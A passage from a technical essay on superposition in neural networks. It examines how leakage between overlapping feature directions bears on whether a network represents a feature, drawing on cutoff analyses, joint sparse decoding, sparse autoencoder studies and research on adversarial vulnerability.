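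However, the approach has the advantage that it doesn't require knowing how many features are active. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when directions are random draws from a normal distribution, the leakage onto absent features has a standard deviation of exactly $\|h\|/\sqrt{d}$ for an activation vector $h$. One can therefore calculate the noise level from the vector's length.

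Many language models rescale their activation vectors to length $\sqrt{d}$ before passing them to a layer. Vompa points out that this rescaling changes signals and leakage by the same factor, so it doesn't affect whether a cutoff can separate them. If the feature directions are random, it also brings the standard deviation of the leakage to 1. A fixed cutoff of about 4.4 then keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5%, however many features are active.

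The signal weakens as more features become active. After rescaling, a full-strength feature has an average projection of about $\sqrt{d/k}$ when $k$ features are active, which is 7.1 for 20 features and 4.5 for 50. With 50 active, the same cutoff of 4.4 would miss nearly half of them. A cutoff based only on the noise limits false alarms but not misses, so it can justify calling a high projection a signal but not calling a low one noise.

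This view also depends more on the inputs than it appears to. A layer with no active features has no leakage, so "pure noise" for the French feature has to mean the leakage on texts that aren't French. To know how large that leakage tends to be, we need to know which other features those texts activate.

### Few errors or no errors

The cutoff and the layer's width can also depend on how we count errors. We might require the expected number of errors to be close to zero, or every output to be correct on almost every input. Li and colleagues show that these requirements can differ greatly, because errors may come in clusters.

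For single features, the two requirements need the same width in the limit of large $k$ and $n/k$:

$$d \approx k\left(\sqrt{2\ln k} + \sqrt{2\ln(n-k)}\right)^2 .$$

The best cutoff is roughly halfway between the largest expected leak and the smallest expected true projection. It lies above 1/2 because there are many more absent features than active ones, so the largest leak is further from 0 than the smallest true projection is from 1. In the example with 20 active features, the paper's formula gives a cutoff of about 0.65, close to the 0.62 that minimises the expected number of errors.

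This agreement no longer holds when the network combines features. Suppose it computes the AND of every pair of features by adding their projections and checking whether the sum exceeds 3/2. If one absent feature has an unusually large leak, it can produce a false AND with many of the active features at once. Most inputs have no errors, but a few have so many that they can dominate the average.

When $n$ is vastly larger than $k$, this cutoff requires about $16\,k\ln n$ dimensions to keep the expected number of false or missed ANDs near zero, but only $8\,k\ln n$ to get every AND right on almost every input. The best cutoff lowers these figures to $4\,k\ln n$ and $2\,k\ln n$.

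A layer's average number of errors can make it look hopeless even when it makes no errors on typical inputs. In an extreme simulation, Li and colleagues used 1,024 active features out of $1024^{64}$, far more features than any network could have. All 4,096 simulated inputs gave perfect results, yet the calculated average was about $2.8 \times 10^{19}$ errors per input.

The statistical view concerns whether a feature is represented on a particular input, so a low error rate on typical inputs seems more relevant than an average dominated by rare, extreme cases. But a wrong projection that spoils a thousand later computations may matter much more than one that spoils none. To decide how heavily to count an error, we need to know what the network does with the projection.

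### Whose costs?

Suppose two researchers find a projection of 0.6 along the French direction. The first is looking for every trace of French and considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, so she uses a cutoff of 0.58. The second wants a list of features he can rely on and uses 0.67. If what the network represents depended on how bad an observer considers each kind of error, both would be right, even though she says the network represents the text as French and he says it doesn't.

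This makes representation depend on the researcher, when it should depend on the network. The researchers agree on the activation vector, the leakage and the probability that French is active. They disagree only about how much evidence they want before recording French as active. Each has a reason to use a different cutoff because errors have different consequences for them, but changing those consequences would not change the network.

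The harm that errors do to the network's own performance is a better basis for the cutoff, but it isn't obvious how large that harm is. In the toy models, the training loss penalizes every error, and training adjusts the bias accordingly. A language model's loss applies to its predictions of the next word, not directly to its French feature. Mistaking English for French may do no harm if it doesn't affect later layers, or a lot if it makes them predict French words. The harm therefore depends on the later components that read the direction, so the statistical view needs the reader view to set its cutoff.

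A defender could avoid the problem by reporting a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. At a projection of 0.6, French has a 23% chance of being active. However, this is the probability an observer should assign after learning the projection, the prior and the noise level. The network itself may not encode or use that number, so it doesn't follow that the network represents French with 23% confidence.

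The Bayesian calculation estimates whether the French feature is active, meaning whether an earlier part of the network wrote it into the vector. That is settled before we choose a cutoff, just as the cutoff on a blood test affects who is diagnosed but not who is ill. So 0.62 may be the best cutoff for guessing whether the network wrote the feature into the vector without being what makes the network represent French.

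The defender could reply that writing French into the vector isn't enough. If leakage hides the signal, a component that receives only the projection can't recover it, and a signal that nothing can recover seems unlikely to represent anything. On this version of the view, standing out is part of what it takes to represent French, not just a test for it. The view then allows for misrepresentation, since a leak of 0.7 would falsely represent French, but it also implies that a genuine signal reduced to 0.5 by interference would represent nothing.

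This reply gives the view some explanatory value, but whether a signal can be recovered depends on the decoder, as in the toy models.

### Leakage that carries information

The calculations so far treat leakage as unrelated to the feature it affects. That is a poor assumption for a feature like "Christmas", which the word model described earlier reconstructs better when related words are active.

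Interference can help a model reconstruct a feature when related features have similar directions. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, the directions for the twelve months form a circle, and those for seasonal words lie near the months they occur with. An active "December" therefore adds to the reconstruction of "Christmas". If all twelve months are active, their contributions almost cancel, so a list of months doesn't produce a false "Christmas".

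The effect is even stronger for words about the Beatles. When "Beatles" or a band member's surname is the only active word, the model barely reconstructs it, but in real passages the reconstruction explains more than half of each word's variance. Treating all leakage as noise and removing it would remove most of what makes these words recoverable.

A linear network shows the mechanism most clearly. If the data vary in no more than $d$ independent directions, the best network reconstructs every feature perfectly, and the leakage onto feature $i$ is

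$$\text{leakage}_i = (1 - \|W_i\|^2)\,x_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the feature's strength relative to its average. A column with a squared length of 0.2 contributes one fifth of the feature's value directly, and related features supply the other four fifths. Leakage is then proportional to the signal and contains no noise at all.

Real text only approximates this ideal, so the model still has to filter out some harmful leakage. But training often favours helpful leakage. Recovering 10,000 features separately requires about 10,000 columns of length 1, whose squared lengths total about 10,000. For the linear solution in 1,000 dimensions, the total is only 1,000. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, therefore favours arrangements in which features support one another. Very narrow layers also favour these arrangements.

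Helpful leakage changes the statistical calculation. Suppose that "Christmas" contributes 0.2 to its own projection and that related words usually add another 0.6 when it is present. The projection then averages 0.8 with the word and, on most texts, about 0 without it. With the same noise and prior as before, the best cutoff for equal costs is about 0.56. This cutoff works well on ordinary texts, but a passage about December that contains all the related words and never mentions Christmas could reach 0.6. That is above the cutoff, so under this view the passage's activation would represent "Christmas".

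### Evidence for a feature and a token of it

A defender of the statistical view may answer that the December passage contains evidence of Christmas without representing it. The word "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, just as hoofprints make it more likely that a horse was there, but hoofprints aren't a thought about a horse. On this reply, the leakage is part of the representation of "December" and only carries information about "Christmas".

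The distinction is sound, but the statistical view gives little basis for using it. On that view, a high projection counts as a token because it is good evidence that the feature is present. If leakage from "December" is equally good evidence, a defender of the view needs some further reason to exclude it.

The indirectness of the evidence can't be the whole reason. Someone who concludes that it is Christmas from a decorated tree and the date certainly tokens that content, although other thoughts led to it. The network seems to lack a comparable step. Writing "December" into the activation vector automatically produces a projection along the "Christmas" direction, before any component has made an inference from it. If a later neuron responds to that projection and its output leads the network to treat the text as being about Christmas, there is a better case for a token, but that case rests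 on the neuron's response.

The defender could instead count only the 0.2 of the projection that the word "Christmas" itself contributes. This would exclude the December passage, but it would also make the token count as very weak in an ordinary Christmas story, where the total projection is 0.8 and the network easily recovers the word. The feature stands out in that story because of leakage, which this method would ignore.

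Unusual combinations make the problem worse. Vompa mentions "Christmas in July" as a case where familiar context can't help the network recover a feature. With the numbers above, such a text might have a projection of only 0.2 along the "Christmas" direction, while the December passage that never mentions Christmas has one of 0.6. Any cutoff that accepts the first text therefore also accepts the second. The vectors do differ in other directions, since the first text also has a large projection along the "July" direction and the second along the "December" direction.

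## The view that only the whole activation vector settles which features are present

A defender of the whole-vector view would say that cases like "Christmas in July" show why a cutoff shouldn't be applied to a single projection. On this view, a network represents a feature on a given input if the feature belongs to the best account of the whole activation vector, where an account is any list of features and strengths that adds up to the vector. A procedure that looks for the best account is called a joint decoder because it estimates all the strengths together.

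### Accounting for the contract first

Suppose the pentagon's directions have length 1, and French's two neighbours are the contract feature and a feature for "the text is about dogs". An English contract has the same projection along the French direction as a text with only French active at strength 0.309, but the two texts have different projections along the other directions.

| Active feature | French | Contract | Dogs | Fourth feature | Fifth feature |
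|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract at 1 | 0.31 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| French at 0.309 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Orthogonal matching pursuit, one of several joint decoders that Vompa describes, can use these differences. It picks the feature with the largest projection, finds the best strengths for all the features picked so far, subtracts their contribution from the vector, and repeats on what is left. On the English contract, it picks the contract feature at strength 1. Subtracting that leaves nothing, so the 0.31 along the French direction disappears. On the other text, it picks French at 0.309, and again nothing is left. The joint decoder gets both texts right, whereas the bias in the toy model couldn't remove the interference without also removing the weak signal.

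The joint decoder also estimates strengths more accurately. If the French and contract features are both active at 1, each leaks into the other, so the toy readout with a bias of −0.447 gives 1.45 for both, while the joint decoder gives the correct value of 1.

### Finding the sparsest account

Different combinations of feature strengths can produce the same activation vector. In the pentagon, the vector for the English contract is also the sum of French and the fourth feature at strength 1.62 each. And because the five directions add up to zero, raising all five strengths by the same amount leaves the vector unchanged. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a decoder therefore needs a principle for choosing among these combinations whenever features outnumber dimensions.

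Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, uses sparsity as that principle. It looks for the account with the fewest active features:

$$\text{minimise the number of nonzero } x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i w_i = h .$$

Suppose the true account has at most $k$ active features, and a different account with at most $k$ features gives the same vector. Subtracting one from the other leaves a weighted sum of at most $2k$ feature directions that equals zero. If no set of $2k$ or fewer directions can sum to zero with nonzero weights, no such second account exists, so the sparsest account must be the true one.

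Checking every possible set of features would take far too long, because there are about $3 \times 10^{33}$ ways to choose ten active features from 10,000. A method called basis pursuit instead minimises the total strength, $\sum_i |x_i|$, which a computer can do efficiently. For the English contract, the contract feature alone has a total of 1, compared with 3.24 for French and the fourth feature together.

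Minimising the total is certain to find the true account when combinations of up to $2k$ directions have roughly the length they would have if the directions were perpendicular, so that they never come close to cancelling. This condition is somewhat stronger, but random directions almost always meet it when the number of dimensions is at least a constant times $k\log(n/k)$.

Real activation vectors also contain noise, so a decoder usually has to allow for some error. A common method minimises

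$$\tfrac12 \Big\| h - \sum_i x_i w_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |x_i| .$$

The penalty $\lambda$, which someone has to choose, brings back a kind of cutoff, because the decoder includes a feature only if it improves the fit enough. With $\lambda = 0.1$ in the pentagon, the decoder leaves out French if its strength is 0.1 or less and no other feature is active. If the contract feature is active at 1, the decoder leaves out French at a strength of about 0.076 or less. Both values are far below the toy model's 0.309, since the decoder has already accounted for most of the contract feature's leakage.

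### Linear representation without linear accessibility

It is easy to assume that if a network writes features as directions, later layers can also read them with dot products. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate these two claims. Linear representation is the familiar assumption that the activation vector is a sum of scaled feature directions. A feature is linearly accessible if there is also a fixed reading vector $r_i$ such that

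$$|r_i \cdot h - x_i| < \varepsilon$$

on every input under consideration. Both of Hänni and colleagues' definitions of linear representation concern readouts, so they are closer to what Garg and colleagues call accessibility.

The reading vector doesn't have to be the feature's own direction. If French and contract were the only two features in the plane, one could read French along a direction perpendicular to the contract direction, with no leak from the contract feature. In the pentagon, this reading vector still removes that leak, but it doubles the leak from the dogs feature, from 0.31 to 0.62.

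Linear accessibility requires a much wider layer if it has to hold for every combination of $k$ active features. Basis pursuit can recover all such combinations exactly with about $k\log(n/k)$ dimensions. For a fixed error $\varepsilon$, Garg and colleagues prove that linear readouts need at least about

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{n}{k}$$

dimensions, and that about $k^2 \log n$ are enough.

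The proof of the lower bound starts with the matrix of overlaps between every reading vector and every feature direction. This matrix has rank at most $d$, but a large matrix with diagonal entries near 1 and very small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If $d$ is too small, every large group of features must therefore contain a pair in which one leaks into the other by more than $\varepsilon/k$. Such pairs are so common that some feature receives leaks of this size from at least $2k$ others. At least $k$ of these leaks have the same sign, so an input that activates only $k$ features with same-sign leaks produces an error larger than $\varepsilon$.

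The limit still applies after adding a bias and a ReLU. Garg and colleagues show that the same lower bound holds for on-off features even when a readout only has to put one weighted sum above or below a cutoff. A neuron in the next layer is such a readout.

To illustrate the gap, Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a million features with 100 active at once. They estimate that a nonlinear decoder needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000, while a typical language model has 4,096. The estimates leave out the unknown constants in the formulas, so they give only a rough idea of scale. The theorem for graded features also doesn't strictly cover this example, because here it applies only to errors above 2.2, and no feature has a strength above 1.

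The $k^2$ limit is also for worst-case inputs. On typical inputs, single projections work with far fewer dimensions. For a million features with 100 active, Li and colleagues' formula gives about 6,900. A model with 4,096 dimensions would still have too few for a cutoff on each projection to work, but the shortfall is much smaller than if 20,000 were needed.

### An English contract about dogs

Joint decoding can also go wrong, even with only two active features. Suppose that an English contract for the sale of a dog activates the contract and dogs features at 1. The sum of their directions points exactly along the French direction:

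$$w_{\text{contract}} + w_{\text{dogs}} = 2\cos(72^\circ)\, w_{\text{French}} = 0.618\, w_{\text{French}} .$$

A text with French at strength 0.618 and no other active features would have the same vector. The toy readout, with its squared length of 1.447 and bias of −0.447, gives

$$\text{French: } 1.447 \times 0.618 - 0.447 = 0.447, \qquad \text{contract and dogs: } \text{ReLU}(1.447 \times 0.191 - 0.447) = 0 .$$

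It reports the feature that is absent and misses the two that are present. The sparsest account is wrong in the same way, because it explains the vector with one feature, French, instead of two. The earlier guarantee doesn't apply here. Any three directions in a plane have some combination that cancels out, so in the pentagon the guarantee covers only inputs with a single active feature.

More computing power would not help because, as Shi and colleagues note, no decoder can separate two inputs that have the same activation vector. Knowing more about the features' strengths would help. If every feature is either 0 or 1, French can't have a strength of 0.618, and contract plus dogs is the only combination that gives this vector. Among the 32 combinations of five on-off features, the only two that share a vector are the one with no features active and the one with all five. Noise could still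 cause errors, because the vector for French at full strength is only 0.38 away from the vector for contract plus dogs.

If strengths vary continuously, two neighbours will almost never be active at exactly the same strength, so a vector that points exactly along the French direction almost certainly comes from French alone. Unequal strengths are harder to interpret. Suppose the contract feature is at 1 and dogs at 0.5. French at 0.309 and the contract feature at 0.5 would produce the same vector. Both accounts have two features, so counting features doesn't distinguish them. Minimising the total strength favours the false account, which totals 0.81, over the true one, which totals 1.5.

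Bayes' rule gives the true pair, contract and dogs, the higher probability. Suppose that exactly two features are active, that every pair is equally common and that strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The possible vectors for contract and dogs then fill an area of 0.59 in the plane, while those for French and contract fill 0.95. Each pair has the same total probability to spread over its area, so contract and dogs are about 1.6 times as likely as French and contract to have produced this vector, which is a probability of 62%.

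Exact collisions like these are much less of a problem in wide layers. With random directions in 1,000 dimensions, no set of 1,000 or fewer directions can cancel out, so two accounts with up to 500 features each never give the same vector. But related features may share a small part of the space, as the months do in the word model, where their directions form a circle. If the twelve directions were evenly spaced in a plane, "November" and "January", each at strength 1, would add up to "December" at 1.73. The sparsest account of a text that mentions November and January would then be "December", unless the decoder rules out strengths that high.

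### What the best account depends on

On the whole-vector view, whether the dog contract's vector represents French depends on which strengths are possible and on the decoder's dictionary, the set of features it may use. If the dictionary doesn't include French, the sparsest account of the same vector is contract and dogs.

A defender can reply that these are facts about the network, not the researcher's choices. The network either has a French direction or it doesn't, and its earlier layers write features either at varying strengths or only at full strength. This reply works well for toy models, where we can inspect the directions and know how the researchers generated the inputs.

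In a trained network, researchers have to estimate the dictionary from activation vectors. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite classical results showing that this is possible in principle if the features are sparse and occur in enough different combinations, but their experiments show how difficult it can be in practice. They trained sparse autoencoders on data in which some combinations of features never occurred, then tested them on those combinations. The autoencoders did badly, and using their directions in an iterative joint decoder did not solve the problem. With the true directions, the same decoder recovered the features almost perfectly at every scale tested, so the main problem was that the learned directions were substantially wrong. A joint decoder with a bad dictionary can still produce a sparse account of a vector, but that account may have little to do with the features the network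 encoded in it.

It is harder to find a fact about the network that determines what makes an account best. For contract at 1 and dogs at 0.5, counting features gives a tie, total strength favours French and contract, and probability favours contract and dogs. Probability seems the best of these standards because it uses what we know about how the features occur. But using it turns the whole-vector view into the statistical view applied to all features at once, so it faces the same objection, that the 62% may describe the observer's knowledge and not the network.

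### A decoder that the network does not run

Suppose the joint decoder correctly identifies the English contract and leaves out French. A linear component in a later layer still receives the projection of 0.31 and makes "le" more likely, so the best account of the vector differs from how the network uses it. If the network never runs the joint decoder, it is hard to see how its output could determine what the network represents. The decoder might only show what information the vector carries.

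A single layer can't do much joint decoding, because each of its neurons applies a bias and a nonlinearity to one weighted sum. With two layers, a network can make simple corrections. Let $p_{\text{contract}}$ and $p_{\text{French}}$ be the two projections, and suppose that the network computes

$$c = \text{ReLU}(1.447\,p_{\text{contract}} - 0.447), \qquad \text{French estimate} = p_{\text{French}} - 0.309\,c .$$

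On the English contract, $c$ is 1 and the French estimate is 0. When French is the only active feature, at strength 0.309, the contract projection is 0.10, so $c$ is 0 and the correction removes none of the French signal. The correction is imperfect, since a contract feature at strength 0.5 still leaks about 0.07 into the French estimate.

Training can produce corrections of this general kind. Shi and colleagues describe a small network that learned to compute absolute values with shared neurons. One neuron contributed to an output it shouldn't have affected, another neuron inhibited that output, and a ReLU set any negative result to zero.

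The objection would not apply to a network that ran a full joint decoder itself. The dictionary and the penalty would be in the network's weights, so no researcher would have to choose them, and its later layers would use the features the decoder found. The whole-vector view would then also meet the reader view's requirement that the network use what it represents.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can perform iterative sparse decoding. In their construction, each layer performs one step. An attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the input, compares the measurements predicted by the current estimate with the actual ones and corrects the estimate. ReLU neurons then shrink the estimated strengths and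 set the small ones to zero. With enough measurements and no noise, the error falls exponentially with the number of layers. Vompa infers that language models could pack features more densely than ordinary sparse autoencoders can read.

But the theorem concerns a different problem from superposition. The transformer receives the measurements and the numbers that define how each was made in its prompt, and has to find an unknown sparse list. A language model reading an English contract isn't given its own feature directions in the prompt. The construction also uses $2n+2$ dimensions at each position, partly to store a separate estimate for each of the $n$ strengths. A layer with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions has no room for a separate estimate of each feature's strength.

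Liu and colleagues used lists of 20 numbers, three of them nonzero, with ten measurements. The smaller of their two transformers had 42 dimensions, enough to hold the full list. Both transformers predicted new measurements more accurately than standard iterative methods did with the same number of steps. This is consistent with the transformers having learned an iterative decoder, but accuracy alone doesn't establish how they made the predictions.

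Vompa provides some indirect evidence from a real language model, Qwen3-4B. He replaced the activation vectors in one layer with reconstructions from different sparse autoencoders and measured how much this increased the model's loss at predicting text. A standard autoencoder, which estimates the features in one pass, raised the loss by 0.100, while one that used 32 steps of matching pursuit raised it by only 0.041. The second autoencoder therefore preserved more of the information the later layers use.

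But another iterative method, which repeatedly corrects all the strengths and keeps only the largest, raised the loss by 0.132 after 16 steps, more than the one-pass autoencoder did. Joint decoding by itself therefore can't explain the improvement. Vompa's explanation is that a few very large strengths dominate the model's activations, and that matching pursuit subtracts these first, before they can distort the estimates of weaker features. The test also measures only how well a reconstruction preserves information, so it doesn't show whether the later layers do any joint decoding themselves. Vompa says the connection between his results on linear accessibility and how language models work is speculative.

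## What experiments show about weak activations in trained networks

A single leak of 0.31 is too small to activate the French neuron, which has a bias of −0.5, but many small leaks together may still activate it and change what the network does. Researchers have tested this, mostly by searching for inputs on which interference most disrupts the network. They have also tried to distinguish leaks from weak genuine signals, which has proved harder.

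### How small leaks add up

In the earlier example of a layer with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, two feature directions typically overlap by about 0.03, and about 5,000 features have a positive overlap with French. Suppose someone slightly raises the strength of each of these 5,000 features in proportion to its overlap. Raising them by 0.003 on average adds about 0.6 to the projection along the French direction. Each feature contributes only about 0.0001, which is thousands of times too small to overcome the bias alone, but the bias acts on the total, so the neuron outputs 0.1 even though French is absent.

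The result depends on matching the changes to the overlaps. If we assign the same 5,000 increases to features at random, positive and negative leaks mostly cancel, and the projection typically moves by less than 0.01. Ordinary inputs are much more like the random case. Training sets the bias according to the leakage that ordinary inputs produce, so there is little pressure to protect against a coordinated change that almost never occurs in the data.

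Interference between features could help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues proposed the connection in 2022 and found support for it in toy models. Gorton and Lewis add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that the error can grow from layer to layer, because a false activation in one layer becomes part of the input to the next.

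### Attacks on toy models and image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature was active from always to a tenth of the time. Sparser data led to more superposition, and the models with more superposition were more vulnerable to small changes in their inputs. These changes affected the outputs even though the models have biases and ReLUs, which can filter out weak activations.

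The one exception was that vulnerability dropped when the models arranged their features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain this, but a plausible reason is that each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has few sources of interference to combine.

They also tested the reverse direction by training the models partly on attacked inputs. The models became more robust, and superposition fell. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in an ordinary model as in a robust one.

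The evidence from real networks is less direct. Nobody can yet control the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis compared ordinary and robust versions of one, ResNet18, and estimated superposition from how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed its activations. The autoencoders reconstructed the robust versions' activations better, as expected if those versions had less superposition. Attacked images also activated more of the autoencoders' features. In the last group of layers, a clean image activated 126 features on average, a weakly attacked one 128, and a strongly attacked one 351.

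The increase fits the idea that attacks work by activating many interfering features. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might need more features to describe any unusual activation vector. Gorton and Lewis accept that their measures are indirect and that adversarial examples may also have other causes.

If interference makes a network vulnerable to attack, the overlaps between features should be enough to predict which changes will fool it. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), using small networks that compressed the evidence for several classes into fewer dimensions than there were classes, then had to pick the class with the most evidence. They calculated the most effective change from the geometry of the features and compared it with the changes that a standard attack found. The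 cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random changes had a similarity of about zero.

The geometry also helped explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. As the networks' feature arrangements became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%. The researchers also added a narrow layer just before the output of larger image classifiers, and successful attacks on these networks showed the predicted structure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary.

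Their main small network has no biases or ReLUs, so it doesn't filter out leaks, though they also tested a version with both. The main network picks the class with the highest score, so a small leak can change the answer when two scores are close. The study is therefore good evidence that interference can determine an output, but Gorton and Lewis's toy models are better evidence that leaks can get past a bias.

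These results suggest that a leak isn't necessarily harmless just because a bias would stop it on its own. They don't imply that each small leak represents French. The neuron responds only to the leaks' total, so on the reader view only the total can represent French. The attacks are also weak evidence of how often leaks add up like this on ordinary inputs, because they search for the worst case.

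### What robust networks give up

Robust toy models have less superposition because they store fewer features, according to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026). The study used the same kind of toy model, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. In one experiment, 30 features were strong and the other 70 were one thirtieth as strong. On the two sparsest datasets, ordinary training gave every feature a direction. At all four levels of sparsity, training on attacked inputs made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features.

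The paper says weak features are dropped because a small change to the input easily disrupts them, so trying to reconstruct them adds to the error. The dropped features were exactly the weak ones, but the experiment's design made this likely. The attacks could change an input by about five times the strength of a weak feature, enough to erase or imitate one completely. Missing a weak feature also adds about 900 times less squared error than missing a strong one.

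The toy model gives up the weak features altogether, so no weak signal remains to be confused with leakage. The pentagon's bias makes a similar tradeoff on a smaller scale when it erases weak French signals along with leaks. Nobody has shown that real networks do the same when they become more robust. The paper tests only toy models and names real networks as the next step.

### Whether a remnant of a feature has any effect

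Another way to test whether weak activations matter is to weaken a feature gradually and watch the output. Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, using a network that compresses and rebuilds three-dimensional shapes. They found 512 features with a sparse autoencoder, then removed selected ones in steps of 5%, from full strength to zero. They ran 848,000 of these removals on 53,000 objects.

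As a feature was removed, the error in the rebuilt shape usually followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly over a short interval, and then levelling off. Removing the last 10% of a feature often made little difference, so a faint remnant had nearly the same effect as no feature at all. If the output changed in proportion to the feature's strength, the error would instead grow roughly as the square of the amount removed and rise fastest at the end.

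This resembles the staircase function in the error-correcting layers described earlier, except that here the behaviour emerged in a trained network. The features that mattered most had the sharpest jumps in their curves, usually when about half of the feature was gone.

Less important features behaved differently, with the jump coming early in the removal for some and late for others. A late jump means that a small remnant of the feature still produced much of the feature's effect. So a single rule, such as ignoring everything below a fifth of a feature's usual strength, would be right for some features in this network and wrong for others. Miao and colleagues speculate that the network shifts interference from important features onto unimportant ones, which would move the jump for the unimportant ones, but they did not test this directly.

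Many of the features marked where a point lay along an axis. Although position is continuous, the network mostly encoded it with features that were either on or off within a band of space. When the researchers removed one, parts of the shape disappeared and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding across. A network therefore doesn't necessarily encode a continuous property with a graded activation.

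This result may not carry over to language models. The network predicts whether points in space are occupied, which is nearly a yes-or-no question, and that may explain some of the sharpness. The experiment also weakened features that the autoencoder had found present. Later layers could respond differently to a leak of the same size, because the rest of the vector would usually be different.

### Ratings of strong and weak activations

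If weak activations are mostly leakage, they should fit a feature's supposed meaning less well than strong ones do. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) could check this for some of the features they found in a small one-layer language model. When a feature corresponded to a definite set of characters, such as Arabic script, they could calculate how much more likely those characters were at a given level of activation.

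Abstract features can't be checked against a fixed set of characters, so Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used Claude 3 Opus to rate how well texts matched features from Claude 3 Sonnet. It rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, chosen because their meanings seemed straightforward. At high activations, all the texts fitted the proposed meaning very well. The strongest activations of a Golden Gate Bridge feature were almost all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones also occurred on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions.

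A weak activation on another bridge could have several explanations. It might be leakage from a feature for bridges in general. It might be a genuine but graded response that gets stronger the more a thing resembles the Golden Gate Bridge. Or the researchers might have described the feature too narrowly, in which case the error is in the label, not the activation. A low rating is consistent with all three explanations, because it only measures how well the text matches the label.

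The ratings also leave out the activations most relevant to leakage. Templeton and colleagues rated only activations that were still above zero after the autoencoder applied its bias and ReLU, so the raters never saw any leakage that those steps had removed.

More recent work finds the same general pattern. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) extracted features from a small Llama model and kept only the contexts in which a feature's activation exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold left fewer features, but GPT-4o gave the remaining ones higher interpretation scores. They chose a threshold of 15 to balance the number of features against their quality. They were judging which features would be useful to researchers, and a different purpose could justify a different threshold.

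Poor ratings at low activations don't rule out weak genuine signals either, because they may be rare. Suppose that one text in 2,000 contains a little French, so that the French feature is active at 0.3, and that leakage has a standard deviation of 0.14 as before. A projection of 0.3 is about 9.5 times as likely in one of these texts as in a text with no French. But texts with no French are about 2,000 times as common, so only about one in 200 projections near 0.3 would come from a text with French. A rater would find French in almost none of the texts with projections near 0.3, even though the feature works correctly in the few that contain it.

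### Whose cutoff the autoencoder finds

Most of this evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which have their own cutoffs. The autoencoders in Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. add a learned bias to each feature's score and then apply a ReLU. Training sets the bias to balance reconstructing the activation vector accurately against keeping total feature activation low.

As with the joint decoder, the penalty for activation, $\lambda$, creates a cutoff. In the simplest case, where the autoencoder describes a vector with a single feature, its loss is lowest if it leaves the feature out whenever the projection is below $\lambda/2$. Templeton and colleagues used a penalty of 5, which would put the cutoff at 2.5. On their scale, a projection onto a random direction is typically about 1 in size. With a penalty of 8, the cutoff would have been 4, and some features would have gone from active to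 inactive without any change in Claude. Real autoencoders fit many features at once, so their cutoffs are more complicated, but they still depend on the penalty.

Some other designs learn a separate threshold for each feature, again by trading accuracy against sparsity. Others keep a fixed number of the largest activations, so whether the French feature counts as active depends on how strongly other features are active in the same text.

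Bricken and colleagues used a simple autoencoder because they worried that a more powerful decoder might recover features that the network itself can't access. A simple autoencoder is similar in structure to a layer of the network, so it is a reasonable guide to what a layer could read. But it learned its cutoff from a different loss than the network's, so the network's layers may not use the same cutoff.

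Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, trained several kinds of autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and examined what the learned biases do. In versions that used the same directions for reading and writing features, each feature's bias nearly cancelled the average leakage from other features on inputs where that feature was active. But the bias is a single number, so it can cancel only the average. When a feature is active alongside an unusual combination of other features, the leakage differs from that average, and part of it remains in the reading.

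### Overlaps that occur in practice

The overlap between two directions matters more if the two features often appear together. Costa and Tolooshams therefore propose a measure called effective interference, which multiplies three quantities:

$$I_{ij} = (w_i \cdot w_j) \times P(\text{both active}) \times \langle x_i x_j \rangle .$$

The last term is the average product of the two strengths when both features are active. Suppose every feature has strength 1 when active. If the French and contract directions overlap by 0.31 and one text in 1,000 is a French contract, their effective interference is 0.00031. Two other features might overlap by only 0.03 but occur together in one text in 20, which gives 0.0015, nearly five times as much. A measure based only on angles would rank the first pair higher.

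In the most constrained autoencoders, the overlap among all directions grew during training while effective interference fell from its peak. Features that often occurred together moved apart, while those that rarely did could still overlap.

Effective interference was not always small, though. In autoencoders that could use different directions for reading and writing, positive and negative interactions together equaled about 40 to 50% of the average squared length of the reconstruction. Features that occur together could have similar writing directions in these autoencoders, but the learned reading directions picked up little of the resulting leakage, so neither feature produced much of a false reading of the other.

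The measure is less useful for leakage onto absent features. On the English contract, the autoencoder would ideally give French a strength of zero, so the product of the two strengths is zero and the leak of 0.31 adds nothing to the total. The leak would count only if it exceeded the autoencoder's cutoff, and the autoencoder would then already be treating French as present. Costa and Tolooshams also caution that their measure doesn't show whether an interaction affects the language model's behaviour.

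### Spurious connections

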